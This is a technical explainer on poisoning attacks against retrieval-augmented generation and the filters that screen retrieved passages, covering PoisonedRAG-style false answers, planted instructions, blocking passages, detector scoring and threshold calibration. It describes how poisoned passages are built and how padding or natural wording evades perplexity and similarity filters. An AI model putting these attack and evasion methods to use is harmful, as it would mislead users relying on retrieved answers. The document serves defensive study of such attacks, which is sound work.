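# Detecting poisoned passages with a calibrated retrieval filter: thresholds, true-positive rate and AUROC

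## Poisoned passages and the filter that screens them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads passages fetched from a document collection before it answers a question. This gives the model access to facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data, but it also gives anyone who can add text to the collection a way to influence the answers. A poisoned passage is one that an attacker has planted or edited so that the system fetches it for a chosen question and answers as the attacker wants. One common defence is a retrieval-stage filter, which gives each fetched passage a suspicion score and withholds those that score above a threshold. How well the filter works depends on both the score and the threshold the operator sets.

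### One question through the system

Before users ask any questions, the operator splits the documents into short passages and runs each through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When a user asks a question, the retriever computes its embedding, compares it with every passage's embedding (usually by the cosine of the angle between them, or by their dot product) and returns the k most similar passages. The system puts these top-k passages and the question into a prompt, and the generator, a large language model, writes the answer.

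A typical test collection is the one for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. It holds 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the generator usually receives the top five for each query (k = 5). A passage that reaches the top five therefore makes up a fifth of the passages the generator receives, however large the collection is.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as its running example. In a clean collection, the nearest passages are likely to concern OpenAI and its leadership, and the generator finds Sam Altman's name in them. An attacker can add a short text that begins with the question itself and then reports that Tim Cook left Apple in 2024 to run OpenAI. The embedding of this text lies very close to that of the question, so the retriever returns it. Five variants of the text can take all five places in the retrieved results.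 The generator, instructed to answer from the passages supplied, then names Tim Cook.

The attacker needed only write access to some source of the collection, and succeeded without altering the model, the retriever or the user's question. Zou and colleagues mention Wikipedia edits, fake news and malicious websites as routes into web-based collections, and insiders as a route into company collections. They cite an earlier, deliberately conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Their attacker cannot read the collection or query the generator. The attacker also has no access to the retriever in the black-box version of the threat, but has its parameters in the white-box version, which is realistic when the operator uses a public retriever.

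### What planted text can do

The passage about Tim Cook is a planted false answer, an untrue statement that otherwise looks like ordinary reference text. A planted instruction is a command to output a certain answer whenever the question comes up. It works because language models tend to follow instructions anywhere in the prompt. A blocking passage makes the model reply "I don't know" to a question it could have answered, in some attacks only when the question contains a trigger such as a company's name. Blocking passages can contain instructions, so the categories overlap somewhat.

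In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against one system with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. On Natural Questions, planted instructions produced the attacker's answer for 94% of the targeted questions, and instructions to refuse blocked answers to 85%. PoisonedRAG, which plants false answers, succeeded for 62%.

A planted instruction is probably the easiest kind of poison for a filter to catch, since a command to a language model is unusual in an encyclopaedia. Zou and colleagues point to earlier studies that detected such commands with few errors. A passage that plants a false answer can be fluent and on topic, and may differ from a clean passage only in being untrue.

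### PoisonedRAG and what came after it

Most published defences against RAG poisoning have been tested on false answers made by a single method. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of these defences, and most used PoisonedRAG's passages or others made by its method.

A poisoned passage works only if the retriever returns it for the target question and the generator gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues write one part of the passage for each condition. For the part that carries the false claim, they ask GPT-4 for about 30 words that would lead to the target answer. They then give those words to a model as its only context and ask for a new text if the model doesn't give the target answer, up to 50 times. On average, this took about two attempts. For the part that secures retrieval, the black-box attacker copies the target question,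 since this makes the text closely resemble the question. The copied question also leaves a wording cue that a filter can detect. The white-box attacker adjusts the words of that part to increase the similarity that the retriever computes.

Cruder attacks in the same experiments failed on one condition or the other. On Natural Questions, planted copies of the question alone filled the top five places every time, but the attack succeeded for only 3% of the questions. The false claim alone filled about half of those places and succeeded for 69%. Putting the question in front of the false claim raised the success rate to 97%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several texts, the false claim alone was enough.

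The best-known figures on RAG poisoning are this 97%, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions. All three were measured with 100 target questions per dataset, five planted passages per question, k = 5 and Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. Across eight models and both versions of the attacker, the lowest rate was 74%.

These results are now historical, since Google has withdrawn PaLM 2. The 62% in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark comes from re-running PoisonedRAG's code with GPT-4o-mini both writing the poisoned passages and answering the questions. Part of the drop came from using a weaker model to write the passages. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer for 84% of the questions.

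The amount of correct text in the collection made a larger difference. In the benchmark's tests, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 11% of the target questions when five correct passages were added per question, and for 3% when 30 were added. However, every added passage began with the target question, which let the correct passages compete with the poisoned ones for the top ranks on equal terms. Few real collections offer that much help, so these figures are better read as an upper limit on the protection redundancy can give than as a forecast.

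Planting five passages per question also makes the attack easier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argued that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned passages outnumber correct ones in the top k. That is easy with five, because most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they sampled had fewer than three correct passages in the top five. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage, which repeats the question, says the correct answer is outdated, and adds that the latest data confirm the attacker's answer. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, extended this idea with a passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and explains why the reader should reject it. They compared it with four other single-passage attacks on eight models. No attack was always the strongest, and each of the five defences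 they tried still let attacks succeed in some settings.

The success rate also varies considerably with the generator. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports rates from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. That gap is wide, but with 15 scenarios per model it amounts to 7 successes against 14, which is too few to rank the models.

Ordinary document processing weakens the older attacks. According to *Confundo* (2026), they work only when a document is short enough to escape preprocessing, and slight rephrasing can halve their effect. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that they become much less effective when the system splits documents into chunks and re-sorts the retrieved chunks with a second model. Both papers also present attacks designed to survive these steps, so operators should not count on the protection lasting. PoisonedRAG's released passages are still a standard test,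 and *GuardRAG*, a filter published in October 2026, uses them.

### Where the filter sits

A retrieval-stage filter screens retrieved passages before they reach the generator. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter, RAGuard. The retriever first fetches N passages, more than the k that the generator will read. RAGuard examines each passage and removes the suspicious ones. The generator then receives the k most relevant remaining passages, or all of them if fewer than k remain. If none remain, the system retrieves a larger set, for example 2N passages.

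Fetching more passages provides replacements for those the filter removes and dilutes the poisoned ones, but dilution alone is not enough. When Zou and colleagues let the generator read 50 passages, about five of them poisoned, the attack still succeeded for 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

RAGuard is a content-based detector. It scores a passage from its text and its relation to the query, without using its source. Some other defences clean the collection before any query arrives, by deleting duplicates and statistical outliers or by checking where each document came from. This adds no delay when a user asks a question, but an operator has to judge millions of passages without knowing which question each might target, and closeness to one particular question is one of the clearest signs of a PoisonedRAG passage. Deleting exact duplicates did nothing against PoisonedRAG, because GPT-4 had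 worded every passage differently.

A set-level filter works at the same point as RAGuard but compares the retrieved passages with one another and removes a group of them. TrustRAG, for example, clusters the passages by their embeddings and discards those that look planted. This suits an attack with five paraphrases of one claim, but a single planted passage doesn't form a group, and clean passages on one subject also resemble each other. Zhang and colleagues saw in their benchmark logs that TrustRAG often discarded every retrieved passage, even when all of them were clean. Comparing passages can also be slow. A filter that looks for contradictions between passages took about 7.3 seconds per query on the ordinary processor that Kumar and Sahaym used, compared with half a second for RAGuard.

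Checks during generation leave the passages in place. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one poisoned passage can spoil only one of them. This takes several model calls per question. *RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents the model from another company usually lacks.

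### The four outcomes of a decision

A detector gives each passage a score, and a higher score always means the passage is more suspicious. The filter removes passages that score above a threshold. Suppose 1,000 passages reach the filter, 50 poisoned and 950 clean. Of these, 40 poisoned passages and 19 clean ones score above the threshold.

| | Removed | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
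| Clean | 19 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- True-positive rate (TPR), the share of poisoned passages that the filter removes: 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80.
- Miss rate, the share of poisoned passages that it lets through: 10 / (40 + 10) = 0.20, or one minus the TPR.
- False-positive rate (FPR), the share of clean passages that it removes: 19 / (19 + 931) = 0.02.
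- Precision, the share of removed passages that are in fact poisoned: 40 / (40 + 19) = 0.68.

The TPR and the FPR each use a single row of the table, so the ratio of poisoned to clean passages does not affect either. Precision uses both rows and falls as poison becomes rarer. The ratio in the example was chosen for convenience, and in practice it depends on the question. Five PoisonedRAG passages take nearly all of the top five places for the question they target, but when Zou and colleagues tried 1,000 other questions, planted passages turned up for 0.3% of them.

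Some papers also report detection accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Here it is (40 + 931) / 1,000, or 97.1%, only 2.1 percentage points above the 95% that a filter would reach by removing nothing.

Papers use different names for these metrics. *GuardRAG* reports a "poisoned document filtering rate" and a "clean filtering rate", which are the TPR and the FPR for retrieved passages. Zhang and colleagues call the miss rate the "false negative rate" in their benchmark. In *PoisonedRAG*, precision and recall measure the attack's success at retrieval, not the performance of a filter. Precision is the share of the top k that is poison, and recall is the share of the planted poison that reaches the top k.

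All of these rates are for a single threshold. If the operator lowers it, the filter might remove 45 of the poisoned passages and 95 of the clean ones. The TPR then rises to 0.90, the FPR rises to 0.10 and precision drops to 45 / 140, or 0.32. Each pair of TPR and FPR is an operating point, and a deployed filter has one at a time. The AUROC, a common summary of how well scores rank poisoned passages above clean ones, is not tied to a particular threshold.

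### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Papers on filters use the word "calibrated" in two senses, and the comparison of defences by Kumar and Sahaym contains both. Threshold calibration means setting the threshold from held-out scores so that the filter meets a chosen error rate. One of their filters scores passages by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. It removes passages that score above the 99th percentile of clean passages, for a target FPR of 1%. Probability calibration means that scores match the observed frequency of poisoning, so about 30% of the passages scored 0.3 are poisoned. Their own learned detector has a score of this type, an estimated probability that the passage is poisoned.

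A filter can have a calibrated threshold or calibrated probabilities without having the other. An operator can calibrate a threshold on perplexity, for example, even though perplexity is not a probability of poisoning. A detector with perfectly calibrated probabilities has no threshold until someone decides whether a 30% chance of poison is enough to withhold a passage. Probability calibration can also be lost without changing any of the filter's decisions. If an operator squares calibrated scores between 0 and 1 and squares the threshold too, the filter removes the same passages, with the same TPR and FPR, but passages of which 30% are poisoned now score 0.09 instead of 0.3.

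## How a filter scores a passage

Every content-based detector scores a passage by some trait that known attacks leave in its wording or embedding, so it misses poisoned passages that lack that trait.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each word of a text a probability, based on the words before it. The perplexity score averages how improbable the words are. For a passage x with n words, w₁ to wₙ, it is the mean negative log-likelihood:

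f(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

Perplexity is defined as e raised to the power f(x), but some papers, including one by Cheng and colleagues, call f(x) itself perplexity. A perplexity filter removes the same passages under either definition, as long as the threshold is adjusted to match.

If a model gives the four words of "Tim Cook runs OpenAI" probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.005, their negative logarithms are 4.61, 0.69, 3.91 and 5.30, so f(x) is 3.63 and the perplexity is about 38. If the last word were "Apple", with a probability of 0.3, f(x) would be 2.60 and the perplexity about 14. The false name therefore adds about 1 to f(x) in this four-word passage, but the same substitution would add only 0.14 in a passage of 30 words. Clean text also contains names to which a model gives a low probability.

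Gibberish has a much larger effect. If an attacker adds four meaningless tokens (words or pieces of words) that each have a probability of 0.0001, f(x) rises from 3.63 to 6.42 and the perplexity rises to more than 600. Perplexity filters for chatbots were originally used to detect gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas proposed them against prompts containing random-looking strings that an algorithm had optimised to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

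Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, tested perplexity against two attacks that use HotFlip, an algorithm that swaps tokens to bring a passage's embedding closer to the query's. The first was the white-box version of PoisonedRAG. The second was Phantom, which plants passages that the retriever returns only when the query contains a trigger word, in this case "iPhone". Filtering by perplexity removed at least 99.6% of each attack's poisoned passages on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

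Perplexity filtering did much worse against AdvDecoding, an attack in which a language model proposes tokens and the attacker keeps those that read naturally and raise the similarity. It removed 55% of this poison on Natural Questions, 62% on HotpotQA and 21% on MS MARCO.

A perplexity filter can completely miss poison written entirely by a language model. Kumar and Sahaym tested one on PoisonedRAG's released Natural Questions passages, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compute the probabilities. At an FPR of 0.5%, the filter missed every passage. GPT-4 wrote the passages in plain, predictable sentences that don't look unusual next to Wikipedia text. But the result depends on who writes the poison. The same kind of filter missed only 6% of the medical passages that Kumar and Sahaym generated themselves from PoisonedRAG's template.

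Cheng and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against PoisonedRAG. It removed 59% of the poisoned passages and 70% of the clean ones on Natural Questions, and 41% of the poisoned passages and 70% of the clean ones on HotpotQA. High perplexity was, if anything, a sign of clean text, so removing passages at random would have worked better.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 99.6% that Kim and colleagues found, since both groups say they tested the white-box attack. Their poisoned passages probably differed. PoisonedRAG's own code starts its optimisation from a copy of the question, which may leave much of the natural wording in place. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the passages in the GMTP tests instead contained 30 optimised tokens and no copy of the question. Different thresholds may also explain part of the gap.

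Because the score is an average, an attacker can also hide strange words among ordinary ones. Adding 40 ordinary words with an average negative log-likelihood of 3 to the eight-token text above lowers its f(x) from 6.42 to 3.57, slightly below the score of the original four words. When Kumar and Sahaym padded their poisoned medical text with real clean prose, the perplexity filter stopped catching it.

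### RAGuard's three scores

RAGuard tries to recover what the average hides. It splits each passage in two, near the middle or at a punctuation mark, and computes f for each half. From these it derives a perplexity difference (PD) and a perplexity maximum (PM), and it adds a text similarity (TS) between the passage and the query:

PD(x) = f(first half) − f(second half)

PM(x) = the larger of f(first half) and f(second half)

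TS(x) = the similarity of the embeddings of x and the query

The difference, PD, is meant to detect passages made of two unlike parts. In a PoisonedRAG passage, the style can change abruptly between the text that gets the passage retrieved and the false claim. If f is 5.0 for the first half and 3.0 for the second, PD is 2.0, so the first half's perplexity is e², or about 7.4, times that of the second. Either half may be the unusual one, so the filter treats both large positive and large negative differences as suspicious. When both halves are gibberish, the difference can be close to zero, and PM is meant to catch those passages.

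A passage that reads well throughout passes both of these tests. The filter therefore also uses a similarity score to flag passages that are unusually close to the question, as passages that copy the question often are. But the retriever selects clean passages for their closeness to the question too, so the most relevant ones are the most likely to be removed. Cheng and colleagues describe the clean passages that RAGuard removes as mostly irrelevant or of low quality, but that seems unlikely for the ones that fail the similarity test.

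RAGuard removes a passage if any of the three scores is extreme compared with those of a sample of passages from the collection. Cheng and colleagues tested it with 100 target questions per dataset, five poisoned passages per question and 15 retrieved passages per query. On Natural Questions, RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's passages at an FPR of 2.8%. It missed 7.9% of planted instructions at an FPR of 5.7%, and 0.2% of blocking passages at an FPR of 9.8%.

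They also ran versions of the filter with some of the tests left out. The results against PoisonedRAG were as follows, with the miss rate before the slash and the FPR after it:

| Tests in use | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD and PM | 10.7% / 4.3% | 35.0% / 2.5% | 29.5% / 4.6% |
| TS only | 30.5% / 4.7% | 79.8% / 13.5% | 50.2% / 11.7% |
| PD and TS | 7.3% / 40.0% | 5.9% / 46.0% | 6.8% / 43.1% |
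| PM and TS | 5.5% / 14.3% | 8.0% / 17.4% | 7.5% / 16.3% |
| Whole-passage perplexity and TS | 19.0% / 13.3% | 42.4% / 13.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |
| All three (RAGuard) | 3.8% / 2.8% | 7.6% / 3.9% | 5.9% / 9.9% |

Whole-passage perplexity does worse than the maximum of the two halves on every dataset in the table, which supports splitting the passage, but the table's rows are inconsistent. RAGuard removes a passage that fails any test, so adding a test can't reduce the number of clean passages it removes. Yet on Natural Questions, adding PM to PD and TS lowers the FPR from 40.0% to 2.8%.

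The miss rates have a similar problem. On MS MARCO, PD and PM together miss 35.0% of the poison and TS misses 79.8%. These add up to 114.8%, so at least 14.8% of the poison must pass all three tests, but the table gives 7.6%. The rows cannot all come from the same thresholds. Kumar and Sahaym found no public RAGuard code that could explain the discrepancy, so the table is weak evidence for how much each score contributes.

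A re-implementation of RAGuard did less well than the original. Using a smaller collection and a different retriever, it missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's released Natural Questions passages at a false-positive rate of 6.5%. Much of its performance depended on the question copied into each poisoned passage, and deleting that question raised the miss rate to 76%. RAGuard has little basis for flagging a passage that is fluent in both halves and no closer to the question than a good clean passage.

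The choice of language model for the perplexities matters less. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the miss rate on Natural Questions was 3.8% with GPT-2, 4.9% with a 560-million-parameter model and 6.6% with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They conclude that larger models work better, but their figures don't support this, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a higher miss rate than the 560-million-parameter one.

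### GMTP

GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) scores only the tokens that did most to get the passage retrieved, rather than averaging over the whole passage. An optimised passage contains what Kim and colleagues call cheating tokens, which raise its similarity to the query but don't fit the surrounding text. These tokens should have a large effect on retrieval and be hard to predict from their context.

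To find them, GMTP computes the gradient of the similarity between query q and passage d with respect to the embedding of each token, eₜ. The length of this gradient shows how strongly a small change to the token would alter the similarity:

gₜ = ‖∇ Sim(E(q), E(d))‖, with the gradient taken with respect to eₜ

The filter keeps up to ten tokens with an above-average gₜ. It then hides them one at a time and uses a masked language model, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides, to compute the probability of the original token. Kim and colleagues used BERT, an early model of this type. Because the gradient also selects ordinary words that matter to the meaning, the filter averages only the five lowest probabilities. They call this average the P-score. A low P-score is suspicious, so subtracting it from 1 would give a score that is higher for more suspicious passages.

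GMTP sets its cut-off at one tenth of the average P-score of 1,000 clean passages that are relevant to their queries. If clean passages average 0.30, for example, GMTP removes any passage whose P-score is below 0.03. A passage whose five least predictable key tokens have probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 has a P-score of 0.0076, so the filter removes it. The filter keeps a passage if those five probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.5.

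In tests with 200 queries per dataset, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the poison from PoisonedRAG, Phantom and AdvDecoding on all three datasets. The result for AdvDecoding is the most informative, since perplexity removed as little as 21% of that poison. Even text that reads fairly naturally as a whole can contain a few influential words that BERT would not have predicted. (Kim and colleagues call their measure the filtering rate. It isn't quite a TPR, because it is negative for one of the other defences they tested, which a share of removed passages can't be.)

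GMTP made retrieval worse when no passages were poisoned, as measured by nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. On MS MARCO, GMTP reduced this score from 0.171 to 0.114 in the Phantom and AdvDecoding tests, while perplexity filtering left it almost unchanged. On Natural Questions, GMTP reduced it less, from 0.418 to 0.389.

The attacks in these tests all optimised their tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how well GMTP detects the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which copies the question in plain English. In that version, the words that matter most to the retriever are likely to be ones such as "CEO" and "OpenAI". BERT should restore these easily, because the false claim that follows usually repeats them. GMTP therefore probably misses much of this poison, as perplexity does. GMTP also needs gradients from the retriever, which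 an operator who rents an embedding model through an interface usually can't get.

RAGMask, a related method from *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), works without gradients. It hides one segment of a passage at a time and recomputes the passage's similarity to the query. If a short planted string brought the passage into the results, hiding that string should cause a large drop in similarity. RAGMask then reranks the passages using the masked versions and keeps the top ones, so it demotes poisoned passages without setting a threshold. A natural false claim whose relevance is spread over the whole text would lose little similarity when any one segment is masked.

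### DRS and other distances between embeddings

Some detectors ignore the wording and use only the position of a passage's embedding. The simplest version, which *Semantic Chameleon* includes in its survey of detection methods, measures the distance from the average embedding of the collection. If e is the embedding of passage x and c is the average, the score is:

d(x) = 1 − cos(e, c)

Straight-line distance from the average clean passage treats every direction of the embedding space alike. Clean passages vary a lot in some directions, for example between subjects, and little in others. A clean passage on a rare subject can therefore be far from the average, while a poisoned passage that deviates slightly in a direction where clean passages vary little can be close to it.

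DRS addresses this by measuring the shift of an embedding along the directions in which clean passages vary little. The operator first computes the covariance of clean embeddings, which describes how they spread. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the directions of spread, and each eigenvalue is the variance in one direction. A standard way to write a score of this type is:

s(x) = the sum, over the low-variance directions, of (shift of x from the clean average)² / variance

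Suppose clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and a filter scores a passage by squaring its shift from the average in each direction, dividing by the variance in that direction, and adding the results. A shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 25 in the second. Euclidean distance would treat the two shifts as equal.

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, offer a reason why poison might stand out in this way. They built poisoned passages by adding text to a copy of a question. When the embeddings of the question and the added text were nearly perpendicular, the combined passage's embedding moved away from the question's at a right angle to it. Its dot product with the question therefore stayed high, and the retriever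 still found the passage. The embeddings of clean passages tended to be nearly perpendicular to the question's. Since the poison stays near the question, it tends to be nearly perpendicular to the clean passages as well.

The attack worked across 225 combinations of medical query set, collection, retriever and added text. Embedding length and ordinary distance didn't separate poisoned passages from clean ones, but a distance that accounts for how clean embeddings are distributed did. Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection with it, including against PoisonedRAG. Their score uses a similar idea to DRS, though the two are not the same.

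Kumar and Sahaym found much weaker results when they measured DRS against PoisonedRAG-style poison. On medical passages it missed 70% of the poison at an FPR of 3.5%. On Natural Questions it missed 85.4% at an FPR of 15.4%, so it removed a slightly smaller share of the poison than of the clean text. It isn't clear why the two sets of results differ so much. The scores are not identical, and the retrievers and collections differ too. In general, though, a score of this type can't detect a false passage whose embedding lies among those of clean passages on the same subject.

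The method is also easy to fit badly. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym estimated the clean spread from only 199 passages, although each embedding had 384 dimensions. A sample that small leaves at least 186 directions with no measured variance, and almost any new passage will shift along some of them. That version removed 94.5% of clean medical passages and 98.5% of clean Natural Questions passages. Its miss rate was close to zero, so it could have looked like an excellent detector if they had not checked the FPR. With more clean passages, the FPRs fell to the 3.5% and 15.4% above.

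DRS is much faster than perplexity or RAGuard because it uses embeddings that already exist and doesn't need to run a language model. On Kumar and Sahaym's computer, it took about 0.4 milliseconds per query, compared with roughly 500 for either of the others.

### Scores learned from examples

A trained detector combines several traits and learns their weights from labelled passages. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, built one for web search, where an attacker writes a page with a planted instruction and uses search-engine tricks to make it rank highly. Their model starts from three numbers:

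- r, the relevance that the search system gives the page for the query.
- a, a search-abuse score, based on how much of the query appears in the title, how densely the page repeats search terms, how much text it shares with another source, and signs of hidden markup.
- i, the likelihood that the page contains an instruction, based on short sequences of words and characters. The character sequences help when an attacker changes the spacing or punctuation.

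It adds the products a × r and i × r, called interactions, and feeds all five features into a logistic regression:

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir

The interactions let the weight of a suspicious sign depend on the page's relevance. The terms containing the search-abuse score, a, add up to (β₂ + β₄r) × a. If β₂ were 1 and β₄ were 3, the score's weight would be 1.3 for a page with a relevance of 0.1 and 3.7 for one with a relevance of 0.9. This makes sense in principle, since keyword stuffing matters most when it has raised the page's relevance. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version with only r, a and i for comparison, and they say it remains unresolved whether the interactions help.

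Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 5,183 scientific abstracts from SciFact, a dataset for checking scientific claims, with malicious pages constructed in four ways. At the chosen threshold, the score flagged 80.4% of the malicious pages in the calibration data and 0.498% of the clean ones. All four types of malicious page were also in the training data, so the 80.4% figure doesn't show how well the score would detect a new type. Training gave the malicious and clean classes equal total weight, whatever their real frequencies, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the output is a calibrated probability.

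SearchInject relies on an instruction score, i, which limits it to poison that contains instructions. A page that states a falsehood but gives no command contains nothing for i to detect, although its search-abuse score may still be high. Among planted instructions, the filter missed those phrased as ordinary questions or conversation more often than most.

Trained detectors can also learn to rely on features that separate poisoned from clean passages only in their training data. When Zhou and colleagues added a marker for the simulated source of each page, the model caught every malicious page in the calibration data. They left the marker out of the main model because it revealed how they had built the benchmark and a real search system wouldn't have it. Other shortcuts are harder to notice than this one, such as a difference in length between the poisoned and clean passages in a training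 set.

CEG-RAG takes its features from the activations of a cross-encoder reranker, a neural network that many search systems use to read the query and a passage together and estimate how relevant the passage is. This is slower than comparing two embeddings, but it lets the network relate individual words of the query to those of the passage. Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, trained a detector on these activations because a poisoned passage may produce an unusual internal pattern even when its relevance score looks normal. The detector learns this pattern from the data, so there is no simple formula for it.

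The training uses multi-instance learning, in which the model learns to classify both a group of examples, here the passages retrieved for one query, and each example in it. CEG-RAG detects whether the group contains poison, finds the suspicious passages and replaces them before the generator answers. On MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, Moradi and colleagues report a TPR above 85% for detecting poisoned sets and above 88.4% for locating the poisoned passages, at what they call a "very low FPR".

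The first of these rates is measured on sets of passages, so it isn't comparable with the passage-level figures for the other filters. The tests also used only one poisoning attack. Other attacks could produce different activations, and the detector may not recognise them without retraining. Unlike RevPRAG, CEG-RAG doesn't need the generator's activations, so it works even when the operator rents that model.

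### Filters that return a decision without a score

Set-level filters use the resemblance between poisoned passages as a cue. *GuardRAG* measured this resemblance in 900 cases covering three attacks and three datasets. The poisoned passages were closer to one another than to the clean ones in 896 cases, and a clustering algorithm put all the retrieved poisoned passages into a single group in 862.

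TrustRAG uses k-means, which divides the passages' embeddings into a chosen number of groups around central points, and measures how many word sequences the passages share. It uses fixed cut-offs to remove a group that is suspiciously dense, then has a language model check the remaining passages against information from its training. Cheng and colleagues found that TrustRAG missed 5.9% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions but removed 55% of the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym ran only the clustering stage from the released code on the top ten passages, and found that it removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages and 12% of the clean ones. The filter seems to catch this attack reliably, but the share of clean passages it removes varies a lot with the set-up.

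RAGDefender (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*) estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned and then removes that many. For questions that a single passage can answer, it divides the passages into two clusters and finds the five most prominent terms in the set. Its estimate is the size of the larger cluster if more than half of the passages contain at least three of these terms, and the size of the smaller cluster otherwise. For questions that require several texts, it counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the levels for the whole set.

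Given an estimate of N poisoned passages, the filter lists the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, which is the number of pairs that N passages can form, or one pair if N is 1. It then scores each passage by adding the squared similarities of the listed pairs that include it, subtracting the square instead when a similarity is negative. Finally, it removes the N passages with the highest scores.

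Suppose three of five passages are poisoned, and the clusters contain three and two passages. If the prominent terms appear in the three poisoned passages, which are more than half of the set, the estimate is three and the list has three pairs. Suppose these pairs contain only poisoned passages and each has a similarity of 0.9. Each poisoned passage then appears in two pairs and scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, while the clean passages score 0, so the filter removes the three poisoned passages.

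The clustering method always removes at least one passage, even when there is no attack. Neither of its two clusters can be empty, so its estimate of the number of poisoned passages is always at least one. With five clean passages, the FPR is therefore at least 20%. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests with PoisonedRAG present, RAGDefender's released code removed 88% of the poisoned passages and 5% of the clean ones from the top ten. From the top five, it removed 71% of the poisoned passages and 24% of the clean ones.

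*Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes an attack meant to make poisoned passages less alike by varying the document style, argument, wording and role as evidence of the passages for one false answer. A filter that looks for contradictions has a different weakness. It keeps the largest group of passages that don't contradict one another, and five poisoned passages that agree can easily form that group. This may be why the contradiction filter in Kumar and Sahaym's comparison missed 93.5% of PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages while removing 45.8% of the clean passages.

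Most of these filters return only a list of passages to keep or remove, but the AUROC requires a score for every passage so that each poisoned passage can be compared with each clean one. RAGDefender does compute sums for individual passages, but they depend on the other passages retrieved for the query and on the estimated number of poisoned ones, so a sum of 1.62 need not mean the same degree of suspicion for two different questions. An operator can change TrustRAG's cut-offs and measure the TPR and FPR again, which gives a few more operating points. Computing an AUROC would require a new score for each passage, such as its average similarity to the others, and the result would measure that score rather than the filter in use.

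## Setting a threshold from clean passages

Many classifiers come with a default threshold of 0.5, but a default can fit the scores badly. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a detector of planted instructions, on instructions that lie dormant until a later event, such as the user saying "thanks". The detector flagged 16.5% of the malicious documents at the default threshold and 52.7% at a threshold that flagged 1% of the benign documents.

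Operators usually choose the threshold from clean passages, as follows:

1. Run a sample of ordinary queries through the retriever and collect the clean passages that would reach the filter.
2. Score them with the finished detector, leaving out any passages that helped to build it.
3. Sort the scores and take a high quantile as the threshold, for example the score that only 1% of the passages exceed.
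4. Freeze the detector and the threshold.
5. Measure the FPR on clean passages from new queries, and the TPR on poisoned ones.

This procedure needs no poisoned passages until the last step, which suits operators because they have plenty of clean text but can't know what the next attack will look like. However, it controls only the false-positive rate (FPR). If poisoned passages have the same distribution of scores as clean ones, a threshold with an FPR of 1% catches 1% of the poisoned passages. The right target FPR depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common poisoned passages are.

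Checking that a filter has a low false-positive rate (FPR) takes many clean passages. A filter with a true FPR of 1% has about a 5% chance of removing none of 300 clean passages, so removing none of them is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the FPR is below 1%.

### Rules in published filters

RAGuard sets its thresholds from empirical quantiles, so it doesn't need to assume a shape for the score distribution. Cheng and colleagues draw 1,000 random passages from the collection, compute all three scores for each, and treat the most extreme 2.5% in each tail as suspicious.

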